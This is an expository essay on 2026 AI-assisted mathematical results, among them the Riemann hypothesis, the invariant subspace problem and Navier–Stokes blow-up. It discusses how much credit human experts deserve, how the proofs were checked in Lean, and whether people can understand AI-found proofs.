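| Jacobian conjecture | Mathew | – | polynomial map, from Claude | Alpöge | mathematicians, proof assistant |
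| Navier–Stokes with a force | OpenAI | disputed | fluid motion, from the agents | OpenAI staff | Lean |
| 3SUM and shortest paths | – | – | faster methods, from Anthropic's model | – | the two authors |
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge | Alpöge | chain of theta lifts, its length from Claude | Alpöge | Lean, in several separate checks |
| Navier–Stokes without a force | Buckmaster and Alpöge | Buckmaster and Alpöge | – | Buckmaster and Alpöge | unfinished |
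| Spanning trees | – | – | main ideas, from Astra | almost nobody | the three authors |
| Invariant subspaces | Anthropic | Claude, building on OpenAI's model | coupled blocks, from Claude | – | Anthropic staff, Lean, an outside audit |

People had posed all of these problems long before, so "picked by" refers to whoever gave the problem to the machine.

### Unit distances and number fields

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. A square grid with spacing 1 gives about 2n pairs. Some larger distances occur more often in the same grid. For example, most points in a large grid have eight neighbours at distance √17, reached by the steps (±1, ±4) and (±4, ±1). Shrinking the grid by a factor of √17 turns this distance into 1.

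Multiplying primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4 gives even better distances, because each new prime doubles the number of steps. There are 16 steps of length √(5 × 17) and 32 of length √(5 × 13 × 17). But the primes get larger, and the grid has to be larger than the distance, so the number of neighbours per point grows more slowly than any fixed power of n, even n^0.01. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement of points does essentially better. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this by finding arrangements in which the number of neighbours per point grows like a fixed power of n.

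To see how number fields come in, write the point (x, y) as the complex number x + yi. The grid then consists of all a + bi with whole numbers a and b. In this number system 5 and 17 are no longer prime, because 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 17 = (4 + i)(4 − i). We get steps of length √85 by multiplying a factor of 5 by a factor of 17:

(2 + i)(4 + i) = 7 + 6i and (2 + i)(4 − i) = 9 + 2i.

The choice between the two factors of each prime is what doubles the number of steps.

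A *number field* is a larger number system that contains further roots of polynomials. Suppose we allow √2 as well, so that a point has the form a + b√2 + (c + d√2)i, with four whole numbers instead of two. Now 17 splits into four factors, α, α′, β and β′, where

α = 1 + √2 + i√2 and β = 1 − √2 + i√2,

and α′ and β′ are the same numbers with −i in place of i. Multiplying gives αβ = −3 + 2i√2 and αβ′ = 1 − 4i. Both have length √17, but only the second is a step in the old grid. Altogether there are now 16 steps of length √17 instead of eight, and we did not need a larger prime.

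In a suitable field where each point has d whole-number coordinates, a small prime such as 17 can split into d factors. These form d/2 pairs, and choosing one factor from each pair gives 2^(d/2) steps. If each coordinate can take, for example, 100 values, there are n = 100ᵈ points, and 2^(d/2) is about n^0.075. This is a fixed power of n, which the square grid cannot provide. For most families of fields, however, the number of values per coordinate would have to grow with d, and the calculation would fail. The construction needs an infinite series of fields in which that number stays bounded while the small primes keep splitting. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich proved a theorem in 1964 that makes such series possible, and the model used an argument of this kind.

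Number fields do not appear in Erdős's question, so they are an auxiliary object. Liu credits the model with the construction that uses them. The square grid is the simplest case of this construction, so the idea looks natural in hindsight, but the conjecture had stood for 80 years. According to Liu, many mathematicians think the method is new enough for a top journal.

Nine mathematicians verified the argument and wrote an explanation of it. Within days, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos had independently found a slightly weaker disproof. This suggests that the discovery did not depend on one company's staff or one lucky run. But by then the conjecture was already known to be false, and knowing this can help a great deal, as it did with the Nikodym sets.

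### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeros of the zeta function determine how regularly the primes occur. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the zeros have real part 1/2, apart from some well-understood exceptions. Roughly, a zero with real part σ adds a wave of height x^σ to a weighted count of the primes up to x. At x = 10¹², ignoring constant factors, a zero with real part 1/2 shifts the count by about a million, and one with real part 0.9 would shift it by about 60 billion.

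A version of the hypothesis for equations over finite number systems was proved in the 1940s. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov found an elementary proof of some cases. To show that an equation has few solutions, he built an auxiliary polynomial that vanishes several times over at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repetitions, so if it vanishes ten times at each solution, there can be at most 100 solutions. The number of repetitions is called the *multiplicity*, and one checks it by taking derivatives. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so it was unclear how to carry the method over to the original hypothesis.

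Alpöge's work on the final argument began with a result from a rival company, OpenAI, whose release of 6 October included a proof that *Landau–Siegel zeros* do not exist. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that these would be zeros of certain relatives of the zeta function, with imaginary part 0 and real part very close to 1. Andrew Granville, a number theorist who had spent decades on this question, found the proof "quite emotional". Alpöge recognised the proof as a form of Stepanov's method with multiplicity one, and looked for a way to get more.

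Alpöge tells the rest in a four-page announcement, which *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length. He wanted to combine two quite different ideas that were both present in a toy setting. One was new and gave a very simple proof of a famous known result related to the Riemann hypothesis. The two ideas could not simply be copied to the primes, so he looked for a situation in which both had a counterpart. "I guided us to the right situation analogous to that toy setting," he writes.

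That situation involved *automorphic forms*, functions with a great deal of symmetry. A *theta lift* turns one such function into another with a different group of symmetries. Alpöge recalls that he knew they would succeed once he and Claude had seen how to reach multiplicity two and that more lifts would give more multiplicity. Claude then suggested chaining together about √X lifts for a sum over the primes and their powers up to X, with each lift imitating one unit of multiplicity. For X = 1,000,000, that is about a thousand lifts. Alpöge chose this suggestion, out of dozens of surprising contributions from Claude, to show to other mathematicians.

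*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes the structure of the finished argument. The chains of lifts belong to its hardest part, which gives an upper bound of roughly √x on how far certain weighted prime counts can exceed their expected values. For arbitrarily large values of Y, the bound holds for every x in the window from Y to Y^(3/2) (a window starting at 10,000 would end at a million). A zero with real part greater than 1/2 would produce a wave that eventually exceeds the bound in one of these windows, so there is no such zero. The zeros lie symmetrically about the line with real part 1/2, so there are none on the other side either.

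Alpöge supplied the problem, the analogy and the setting, while Claude supplied much of the technical argument and at least one decisive choice. His timeline covers less than six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November, but he had prepared for the problem since he was a student and drew on months of earlier work with Claude.

Alpöge's account is more reliable for the early part than for the late part. He says he has little mastery of the automorphic forms the proof ended up using, and that where Claude was the expert, he was more or less paraphrasing an AI-written summary. Claude also compiled the timeline. The account is therefore fairly direct evidence of what he was looking for, but weaker evidence of how Claude arrived at its suggestions.

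Checking the result needed very little insight into the argument. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a check that a number theorist ran on university servers with the help of Claude Code. All 175,187 files compiled, the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, independently written kernel accepted the 1,484,729 declarations behind them. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that on 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed that the proved theorem matches the statement of the hypothesis already in the library. Mathematicians have only begun the separate task of explaining the proof.

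### Could Claude have done it alone?

Claude arguably did not need Alpöge. He says Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". OpenAI's model had already proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, in a release where most results came from one prompt. The proof that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist was public, so another system could have used it to find the connection with Stepanov.

An earlier attempt suggests the opposite. In August, a member of Anthropic's staff asked Claude to try the Riemann hypothesis. Claude did not succeed but improved a related bound. According to Anthropic, Claude offered to write a paper on this and recommended that a human number theorist validate the findings. Two of the company's mathematicians, including Alpöge, then examined the work.

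However, the August attempt is a poor control. The proof about Landau–Siegel zeros did not exist yet, and the later collaboration probably used far more computing and perhaps a stronger model. Any of these differences could explain why one attempt failed and the other succeeded. Torres also cites a contrast from Quanta Magazine between Alpöge's months of guided work and OpenAI's single prompts, but this comparison has the same weakness because those prompts were mostly for other problems.

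Alpöge contributed a judgement about where to look. He saw that a proof about one kind of zero was an incomplete version of a method for all zeros, and he identified a setting that might complete it. Mathematicians regard this kind of judgement as the core of their expertise, and current models can sometimes exercise it, as the unit-distance disproof shows. Claude would therefore plausibly have found the same route with enough attempts, but we can't tell from the evidence whether it would have needed ten or ten million.

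A fair test would give Claude the literature available in October and the same computing resources Alpöge used, but no advice. The model would have to date from before 20 November, when the proof became public. This test is possible as long as Anthropic keeps the model.

### A five-page counterexample

The *invariant subspace problem* offers a case with less visible human help. A complex matrix always has an eigenvector, a non-zero vector that the matrix only multiplies by a number. The line through this vector is an *invariant subspace*, because the matrix sends every point of the line to a point of the same line. The problem asks whether something similar holds in Hilbert space, the standard infinite-dimensional version of ordinary space. Its points can be written as infinite lists of complex numbers whose squared sizes have a finite sum. An *operator* here is a linear map that stretches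 vectors by at most some fixed factor. Does every operator have a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space? ("Closed" means that the subspace contains the limits of its own sequences.)

Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) traces the history of the invariant subspace problem. Nachman Aronszajn and Kennan Smith proved in 1954 that the answer is yes for compact operators, which behave most like matrices. In 1973 Victor Lomonosov extended this to every non-trivial operator that commutes with a compact one. In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read found counterexamples in Banach spaces, which are more general than Hilbert spaces, but the original question about Hilbert spaces remained open. Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced a positive answer in 2013 and withdrew it when a gap was found a few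 days later. In 2023 Enflo also claimed a positive answer.

On 2 December 2026 Anthropic released a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that proves the answer is no. An internal research model had found the argument on 14 November. The paper builds its operator as a limit of simpler ones, each an extension of a *nilpotent* operator on a finite-dimensional space. An operator is nilpotent if applying it enough times gives zero. For example, (a, b, c) → (0, a, b) gives zero after three applications. Every nilpotent operator on a space of two or more dimensions has invariant subspaces (in this example, the vectors of the form (0, 0, c) are one). The difficulty is choosing the sequence so that none remains in the limit.

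Claude had help from a construction in OpenAI's October release, which it read on 5 November while already working on the problem. The construction answered an easier question. A subspace is *hyperinvariant* for an operator T if every operator that commutes with T, including T itself, preserves it. This is a much stronger condition than invariance, so it is easier to find an operator with no such subspace. OpenAI's model built one from blocks, which it separated with projections that commute with T.

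These projections are useful for the easier question because they must all preserve any hyperinvariant subspace. But they make the construction useless for the harder one. If a projection P commutes with T, then T(Px) = P(Tx), so T sends the image of P into itself. The image is therefore an invariant subspace, which a counterexample must not have. Claude removed the projections and instead coupled copies of the same block by small perturbations. It did this within nine days of reading the construction.

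According to the note at the end of the paper, as described in Matemáticas y sus fronteras, Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument after the discovery, then worked with Claude on the presentation. The decisive step modified a known construction, but Claude had to identify which part to keep and which part made success impossible. In the Riemann proof, Alpöge made the corresponding connection with OpenAI's earlier result.

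Expert advice could have done harm here, as the suggestion to stop Pharos's unaided run nearly did. Experienced specialists had announced proofs that the answer was yes, and one of them might have steered the model towards another. But an adviser who favoured a counterexample could equally have saved time.

The formal proof is short enough for an outsider to examine. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) reports that it has 3,753 lines of Lean in 16 files, about 1/4,500 the length of the Riemann proof. The audit rebuilt the proof from its source, checked it with three kernels and confirmed that the statement concerns Hilbert spaces, not only Banach spaces. It also removed the word "closed" from the statement, which makes the claim false, and the Lean proof failed as it should. The mathematician Cătălin Badea has already published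 a step-by-step explanation of the construction.

### Navier–Stokes with a force

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid such as water moves. Whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. The alternative is *blow-up*, in which the speed grows without limit in a finite time. The official rules also allow an answer in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

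With a force, there is a way to work backwards. We can choose any motion of an incompressible fluid, insert it into the equations and read off the force that would produce it:

force = acceleration + pressure term − viscosity term.

We could therefore choose a motion that blows up, but in general the force would blow up too. The hard part is to find a motion whose infinite terms cancel well enough to keep the force smooth. Without a force, the terms have to cancel completely, so experts expected that version of the problem to be much harder.

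Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa spent several years constructing blow-ups with forces that were not smooth. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Alpöge took up their programme, using several language models. After most of a year of slow progress, on 15 August 2026 they obtained blow-up with a smooth force for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Buckmaster credits Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with the basic idea.

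Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?*, reports that OpenAI heard rumours on 1 September that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. These rumours, which later turned out to be about Buckmaster and Alpöge, and strong results from a new internal model prompted OpenAI to try the remaining Millennium problems. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours on a problem related to the Euler equations and produced a promising result. OpenAI then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes, until about 10,000 were working on it at once.

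The agents worked in groups that tried different approaches and could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI used its coding agent Codex to collect promising results from each group and included them in later prompts to the other groups. The agents found a proof about 88 hours after starting, and formalising it in Lean took another 17 hours. They exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, about 6,500 times as many as Pharos wrote in its unaided run.

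People made at least three important decisions in this project: they chose the problems, moved resources to Navier–Stokes after the Euler result, and set up the exchange between groups. Their choice of problems depended on the rumour that such problems had become solvable. The accounts do not attribute the proof's mathematical ideas to OpenAI's staff, but the phrase "10,000 agents in 88 hours" leaves out a good deal of human direction.

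### The dispute over credit

Buckmaster has published his account of two calls with OpenAI on 6 September. He says the company first told him its model had received only the problem statement. By his account, he learned during the calls that a team had worked on the project, had started with the version without a force, and had first given the model easier problems, including Euler. He also says somebody had used Codex to write the prompt OpenAI showed him.

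He and Alpöge had entered drafts of their own work into Codex, so he asked whether the new model had trained on them. He got no answer at the time and stressed that he was not accusing anyone. Awan reports that OpenAI later investigated and ruled out any influence from his prompts from the preceding two months, including through training. It also said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's unpublished work before it became public. That period includes the breakthrough of 15 August but not all of the earlier drafts. There is no evidence that OpenAI's model used any of the drafts.

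Buckmaster also argues that a model given only the problem statement would be unlikely to choose the route through a smooth force within a few days, because almost nobody else was working on that route. But a system that tried every permitted answer and searched the literature could have found it by itself. The official problem statement lists the version with a force as one of the permitted answers, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already published their papers. Either way, the setting came from mathematicians, though it is still unclear which of them deserve credit for it.

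The two sides could not agree on how to publish. According to Buckmaster, OpenAI offered either to release its result a day after his and Alpöge's Euler result, or to have him write the paper on Navier–Stokes alone and acknowledge that OpenAI's model had solved the problem. He declined both.

OpenAI released both a written proof and a Lean proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen show, in a paper summarised by Torres, that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one, so somebody still has to check the written argument separately.

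On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a proof of blow-up without any force, written with heavy use of AI and accompanied by about 600,000 lines of Lean. The proof also has a numerical part, which they had not released when Liu described it that month. Terence Tao called the written version readable but incomplete. The case with a force has a complete formal proof, but the more important case without one does not yet have a complete public proof.

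### How far to trust the accounts

Nearly everything in these histories comes from people with a stake in them. Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, and OpenAI has an interest in describing its systems as autonomous. Buckmaster has the opposite interest, since he wants credit for work that people did before OpenAI's run, and this makes his dispute with OpenAI useful. Without his questions, the public might have heard only that a model solved the problem from its statement alone. In the other cases, nobody outside the project has had a similar reason to ask such questions.

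People also remember one suggestion that worked more easily than ten that did not. In a typical account, an expert proposes a setting and the model succeeds in it. We rarely learn how many other settings the expert proposed first, or how often the model failed to use good advice. People seldom write about failed projects. The September run is a partial exception, because we know that OpenAI tried several Millennium problems and concentrated on the one that looked most promising.

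Alpöge's name appears remarkably often. He took part in the work on the Jacobian conjecture, the Hadamard matrices, the elliptic curves of high rank, the Riemann hypothesis and both of his Navier–Stokes projects with Buckmaster. Liu also lists a 108-page manuscript from August, which an internal version of Claude produced under Alpöge's direction. It answers a question from 1947 by showing that the six-dimensional sphere has a *complex structure*, a consistent way to describe it locally by complex coordinates. If Claude needed no expert, we might expect such results to come from many different users.

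But Alpöge also had unusual access to unreleased models, and presumably to a great deal of computing power. A less gifted mathematician with the same access might have had some of the same successes. Anthropic could separate the effect of his skill from that of his access by giving several mathematicians the same internal model, budget and list of problems. The invariant subspace result, in which he has no reported role, shows that his guidance is not always necessary.

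Researchers could measure an expert's contribution to a particular proof more directly by restarting the model just before an important suggestion, such as Alpöge's choice of setting. AI companies can store what this requires, which is every message of the project and the version of the model that wrote it. Ten continuations with the suggestion and ten without it would show roughly how much it helped. Unlike a trial on new problems, this test would work for existing proofs, provided the stored model could not look up the answer. None of the projects described here has published such a test.

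## Whether people can understand the proofs

Computers confirmed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day of its release, but people will need much longer to understand it. Understanding a proof can mean following its steps, seeing why it works, or knowing how to use its idea elsewhere.

A small example is the theorem that the first n odd numbers add up to n². We can check it step by step, since 1 = 1² and adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, turns n² into n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)². Anyone who knows some algebra can follow this, but it doesn't show what odd numbers have to do with squares. A picture shows the connection, because laying 2n + 1 dots along two sides of an n-by-n square of dots makes the next larger square. The same idea works in three dimensions. Starting from one block, wrapping successive layers around three faces of the cube takes 7, 19, 37 and so on, so 1 + 7 + 19 +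 37 must be a cube, and it equals 4³ = 64.

### Two extremes

In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek solved the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, which is whether we can colour the whole numbers red and blue so that no solution of a² + b² = c² has all three numbers in one colour. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. A satisfiability solver produced the 200-terabyte proof, which would take about 250,000 years to read at 25 characters per second. A student could check any single step, but the proof doesn't explain why the colouring fails at 7,825. For another colouring problem, Heule later reused the method of dividing up the search.

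In *A fully automatic problem solver with human-style output*, Ganesalingam and Gowers (2013) allowed their program only moves that a good mathematician would make, and did not let it backtrack. The program has a ranked list of move types and always makes the highest-ranked move available. Deleting facts it no longer needs and tidying up rank highest, followed by applying known facts, and postponing a choice ranks near the bottom.

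One of its proofs shows that if two sets A and B are open, so is their overlap A ∩ B. A set is open if, for each of its points x, there is some distance δ > 0 such that every point closer to x than δ also belongs to the set. The program proceeds roughly as follows:

1. Take any point x in A ∩ B. The goal is now to find a δ that works for x.
2. Since x is in A and A is open, there is a distance η such that every point closer to x than η is in A. In the same way, there is a distance θ for B.
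3. No suitable δ is in sight, so treat δ as already chosen and carry on. Let y be any point closer to x than δ. We need y to be in A and in B.
4. It is enough for y to be closer to x than both η and θ.
5. That is certain if δ ≤ η and δ ≤ θ.
6. Take δ to be the smaller of η and θ.

The program turns each move into a sentence or two and then merges sentences to avoid repetition. A reader can see where δ came from, because the program worked out which conditions δ had to satisfy before choosing it. The last step still relied on people, who had added the smaller of two numbers to a library as a standard solution. Gowers later explained that such a program has no basic move for choosing an object freely because no simple algorithm can carry out the instruction to pick whatever makes the proof work.

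Ganesalingam and Gowers tested their program's output on readers of Gowers's blog. For each of five theorems, they posted three proofs, one each by the program, an undergraduate and a PhD student, and asked for comments on the style. Nobody suspected that a computer had written any of them. In a second test, they told readers about the program and asked which proofs it had written. About half the voters chose correctly, compared with the third expected from guessing. The program's proofs ended with "we are done", which made them slightly easier to identify.

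Many readers disliked the detailed explanation of how the program had found objects such as δ. For an easy proof, they apparently preferred to see such objects introduced without explanation. Ganesalingam and Gowers planned for later versions of the program to write two texts, one giving the finished proof and one explaining how it was found.

The program could solve only routine problems, which existing provers could solve too. It could not argue by contradiction or construct a sequence. When proving that the intersection of two subgroups is a subgroup, it took unnecessary steps using irrelevant facts about inverses. Its successors were meant to solve harder problems by imitating people more closely, but the systems that solved research problems in 2026 learned their methods instead.

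### A nine-page proof and its successors

OpenAI's nine-page proof that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist is terse. Within days of its release, Banks (2026) wrote out every step in *On the OpenAI proof that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist*. The theorem concerns functions that each have an associated whole number q, and it limits how close their real zeros β can be to 1. OpenAI proved that (1 − β) log q is always at least some positive constant, but did not give its value. Banks showed that the constant can be 0.003. For q = 10¹⁰, this means that β is at most about 0.99987.

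*A simpler proof that there are no Landau–Siegel zeros* (Kerr, 2026) started from a draft of Banks's account. Both versions use the fact that a zero too close to 1 would create a strong bias among the primes. For nearly all primes p up to a large power of q, suitably weighted, no square would leave the same remainder as q when divided by p.

For such a prime, raising a + b√q to the power p has almost the same effect as changing the sign of √q. For example, take q = 5 and p = 3:

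(1 + √5)³ = 16 + 8√5 = (1 − √5) + 3(5 + 3√5).

The result differs from 1 − √5 by a multiple of 3. So the polynomial xᵖ − y is always a multiple of p if we insert such a number for x and its partner with the opposite sign for y. Kerr uses this as follows:

1. Take all the numbers n₁ + n₂√q + n₃√2 + n₄√(2q) in which each nᵢ is a whole number from 0 to N − 1. There are N⁴ of them. Insert each number, along with two versions that have some signs changed, into polynomials with three variables.
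2. Let P be a large product of powers of the biased primes. Because so many expressions are automatically multiples of these primes, the polynomials' values can leave relatively few combinations of remainders when divided by P. There are more polynomials with small coefficients than there are combinations. By the pigeonhole principle, two different polynomials must leave the same remainders at every point.
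3. Subtract one from the other. The values of the difference are multiples of P but too small to be anything except zero, so this polynomial is zero at all N⁴ points.
4. By a theorem that David Masser published in 1981, a polynomial that is zero at all these points, without being zero everywhere, has degree at least ((N − 1)/3)^(4/3). Kerr's has at most half that degree, which is a contradiction.

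The count in step 2 works because 4/3 is greater than 5/4. After we divide both sides by a common factor, the biased primes contribute about 4/3 × log N, and the size of the values uses up about 5/4 × log N. Without the bias, about half the primes would be unavailable and the count would fail.

OpenAI's version selects N⁴ rows of numbers one at a time, forms a determinant from them, and shows that the determinant would have to be divisible by a larger number than its size allows. It does not use the pigeonhole principle. Kerr's version has the same central idea but is easier to remember and explain.

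Quanta Magazine reports that Ben Green, a mathematician at Oxford, found another version of the proof, which Terence Tao called "particularly elegant". Jacob Pescador, Kevin Barreto and Roelof van Dijk then modified Green's version. Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, shortened the proof to three pages, although his aim was to use more elementary tools.

A short proof can be harder to follow than a long one. Banks's detailed account is probably better for checking every line, while Kerr's shorter one shows more quickly why the argument works.

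Mathematicians have also started to reuse the idea. *Landau-Siegel zeros over a base field and effective Brauer-Siegel* (2026) extends the question from the rational numbers to larger number fields and cites the versions by Banks, Green and Kerr. The strongest evidence of reuse is Alpöge's work on the Riemann hypothesis, which began with recognising an older method in OpenAI's proof. By contrast, *Consequences of "No Siegel zeros"* (2026) draws conclusions from the theorem, which requires the theorem to be true but doesn't require understanding its proof.

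### From the quasi-Riemann proof to 17 million lines

The same OpenAI release contained a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which *An explicit elementary proof of no Landau–Siegel zeros* (2026) cites as ruling out all zeros with real part above 7/8. Experts worked through this proof in less than two weeks. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), Alexander Dunn calls it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł, who both helped work through the proof, had developed some of its techniques. This must have made the work much easier, because they already knew some of the parts and mainly had to see how the model had connected them.

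The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is much harder to read. Its 17 million lines of Lean came with only a four-page announcement. By 22 November Rubinstein had posted a 265-page draft guide, written with Claude, Codex and Gemini. The guide restricts the argument to the original zeta function and uses the language of classical number theory.

The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from an upper bound for a weighted sum over prime powers and two other estimates. It proves the two estimates from published theorems. The upper bound contains the hardest part of the argument, and the guide reduces it to thirteen numbered hypotheses without proving any of them outright. A reader can therefore see how the Riemann hypothesis would follow from the bound, and what would imply the bound, but has to rely on Lean for the rest. The guide also works through the simplest case of the construction in full,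 which may do more to show why the proof works than further general theory would.

On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, released a much shorter Lean proof of the same theorems. It has a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a readable one of about 300,000. At one line per second, the compact edition would take 21 hours to read and the readable one about three and a half days, compared with more than six months for the original. The readable edition is four times as long as the compact one, which is another sign that length is a poor measure of clarity. Neither edition replaces an explanation in ordinary mathematical language, but anyone writing such an explanation now has far less to search through.

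### A polynomial that counts subspaces

The matroid counterexample was easy to follow from the start, and people disagree only about who understood its significance. Every matroid has a *Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial*, whose coefficients are never negative. A 2017 conjecture was that all its roots are real. A 2016 conjecture was that its coefficients are *log-concave*, meaning that the square of each is at least the product of its two neighbours.

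Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials of matroids need not be unimodal*, print their prompt to the agent Rethlas and its answer. The prompt mentioned only the conjecture about roots. Rethlas started with the 127 non-zero vectors with seven entries, each 0 or 1, where 1 + 1 = 0. It deleted 13 of them: the seven non-zero vectors of a three-dimensional subspace and six others. The remaining 114 vectors define a matroid.

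Rethlas proved that under a certain condition, which holds when few enough vectors are missing, the polynomial simply counts the subspaces whose non-zero vectors have all been deleted. Here there is one such subspace of dimension 0, 13 of dimension 1, seven of dimension 2 and one of dimension 3. The polynomial is therefore

1 + 13t + 7t² + t³.

The polynomial has only one real root, near −0.08, so the conjecture about roots is false. But its coefficients are log-concave, because 13² is greater than 1 × 7 and 7² is greater than 13 × 1.

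To refute the second conjecture, Cheng and Liu used the same method on a larger scale. Deleting a six-dimensional subspace gives the coefficients 1, 63, 651, 1,395, 651, 63 and 1. They then deleted 589 more vectors, chosen to complete no further subspaces of dimension two or more. This raises the first 63 to 652, so the coefficients now begin 1, 652, 651, 1,395. They are not log-concave, because 651² is less than 652 × 1,395. They also fall from 652 to 651 and then rise to 1,395, which log-concave coefficients cannot do.

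Liu concludes from this case that understanding still needs human experts, because people had to extract the general method. The agent's answer weakens this conclusion, because it already contained the general counting rule, with a proof, and that rule is a large part of Cheng and Liu's main theorem. Cheng and Liu added a geometric explanation, a formula for a related polynomial, and examples over every finite field, and they noticed that the method could refute more than one conjecture. Rethlas wasn't instructed to look for further uses, so its failure to offer one doesn't show that it couldn't have found one.

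The agent's logs also record how it arrived at the idea, which published proofs usually leave out. In one of four earlier approaches, Rethlas found numbers that would have given a polynomial with non-real roots, then proved that no matroid had those numbers. It therefore looked for a family of matroids that were certain to exist and easy to calculate with, which led it to delete vectors from a complete space. Cheng and Liu reconstructed this history from the logs, so readers can learn something about how to find such examples as well as how to check them.

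Other mathematicians soon studied where the coefficients do behave well. *Unimodality of Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials of sparse paving matroids* (2026) proves that for one large class of matroids, the coefficients rise to a single peak and then fall.

### Measuring surprise

A numerical measure would make it easier to compare such cases. Das and Banerjee (2026), in *Proof Perplexity*, propose one for Lean proofs, based on how hard it is to recover each step from the library Mathlib. Each step gets a recoverability α, which is the smaller of two scores:

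- **Search:** an automated prover tries to prove the step again from Mathlib and the earlier steps. If the original proof has size w and the new one has size v, the score is 1 − v/w. If the prover fails, the step gets the minimum score.
- **Typicality:** a statistical test compares features of the step, such as the results it cites, with those of existing theorems. The score is close to 1 if the step looks normal for some area of Mathlib.

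The surprisal of a step is −log α, and the *proof perplexity* is

exp(Σ w · (−log α) / Σ w),

where the sums run over all steps. This is a weighted geometric average of 1/α.

Suppose a proof has two steps, each of size 100. The prover rebuilds the first with size 20, which gives a search score of 0.8. That step's typicality is 0.5, so α = 0.5. The prover rebuilds the second with size 30, which gives a search score of 0.7, but that step's typicality is only 0.02, so α = 0.02. The perplexity is √(2 × 50) = 10. If the second step were three times as large and had the same α, the perplexity would be about 22.

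Das and Banerjee applied the measure to a proof by Claude that more than two thirds of the zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2. The proof scored 388 out of a possible 501. An inequality that Anthropic had identified in its report as the new ingredient received a high surprisal, which is some evidence that the measure detects novelty. But 1,992 of the 2,399 steps received the minimum recoverability, so the measure hardly distinguishes between most of the proof's steps. One of these steps was an inequality that John von Neumann proved in 1937, which counted as highly surprising only because nobody had yet added it to Mathlib. One step also has a weight of about 65 million, while the other examples that Das and Banerjee list have weights below 900, so a few steps with very large weights could largely determine the result.

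More importantly, how surprising a proof is differs from how hard it is to understand. Looking at the prime factors of n! + 1 may surprise somebody who has never seen it before, but it takes a minute to understand. A proof made of millions of routine steps could have low perplexity and still be impossible to take in.

Testing readers would be more direct. Researchers could give mathematicians either an original proof or a simplified one, with the same time to study it. The readers would then look for a planted mistake, explain where the argument fails if one assumption is missing, and try to prove a related theorem. These tasks would test whether readers can follow the proof, see why it works and reuse its idea, which counting pages or lines cannot measure.

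### Who writes the explanations

Liu's claim that understanding needs human experts is harder to defend for writing explanations, because models now do much of that work.

| Explanation | What AI contributed |
|---|---|
| Banks, Landau–Siegel | Claude helped with an initial report and an expanded draft |
| Kerr, Landau–Siegel | ChatGPT helped with the mathematics and the text |
| Green, Landau–Siegel | the proof came out of conversations with Astra |
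| Pescador, Landau–Siegel | GPT-6 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 produced the mathematics and the text |
| Rubinstein, Riemann | Claude, Codex and Gemini helped write the guide |
| Sernau and colleagues, Riemann | Claude helped shorten the Lean proof |

Green says of his version that "no human originality is claimed". Barreto's three pages also suggest that simplifying a major proof no longer takes decades of experience, though he started from Green's version and had AI help.

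Models can also supply a unifying concept, which is closer to what Liu means by understanding. Alec Shelley and Henry Bosch had similar results on two problems, one about networks of shortest paths and the other about a kind of billiards. Bosch suggested to the agent Pharos that both might fit a common framework. According to Liu, Pharos took at most an hour to write a manuscript that unified them under one definition. Shelley and Bosch then spent several days simplifying the proof with Claude Fable. Pharos found the definition, but a person had first suspected that one existed. The matroid case was similar, except that nobody asked the agent the second question.

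AI-written explanations still have weaknesses. Liu reports that papers by the agent Danus are hard to read quickly because they compress too many steps and use unusual notation. Rubinstein had help from three AI systems, but his guide still leaves the hardest part unproved. He had only two days, so this may soon change.

In each of these projects, people chose which proof to explain and decided when the explanation was good enough. An expert is more likely to notice when a smooth paragraph has skipped the main difficulty. Banks reworked the draft he had made with Claude and checked every line himself. Kerr told Quanta Magazine, "I generally won't read AI papers directly". He first asks an AI for the main ideas, then tests his understanding by trying to fill in the details himself, and returns with questions when he gets stuck.
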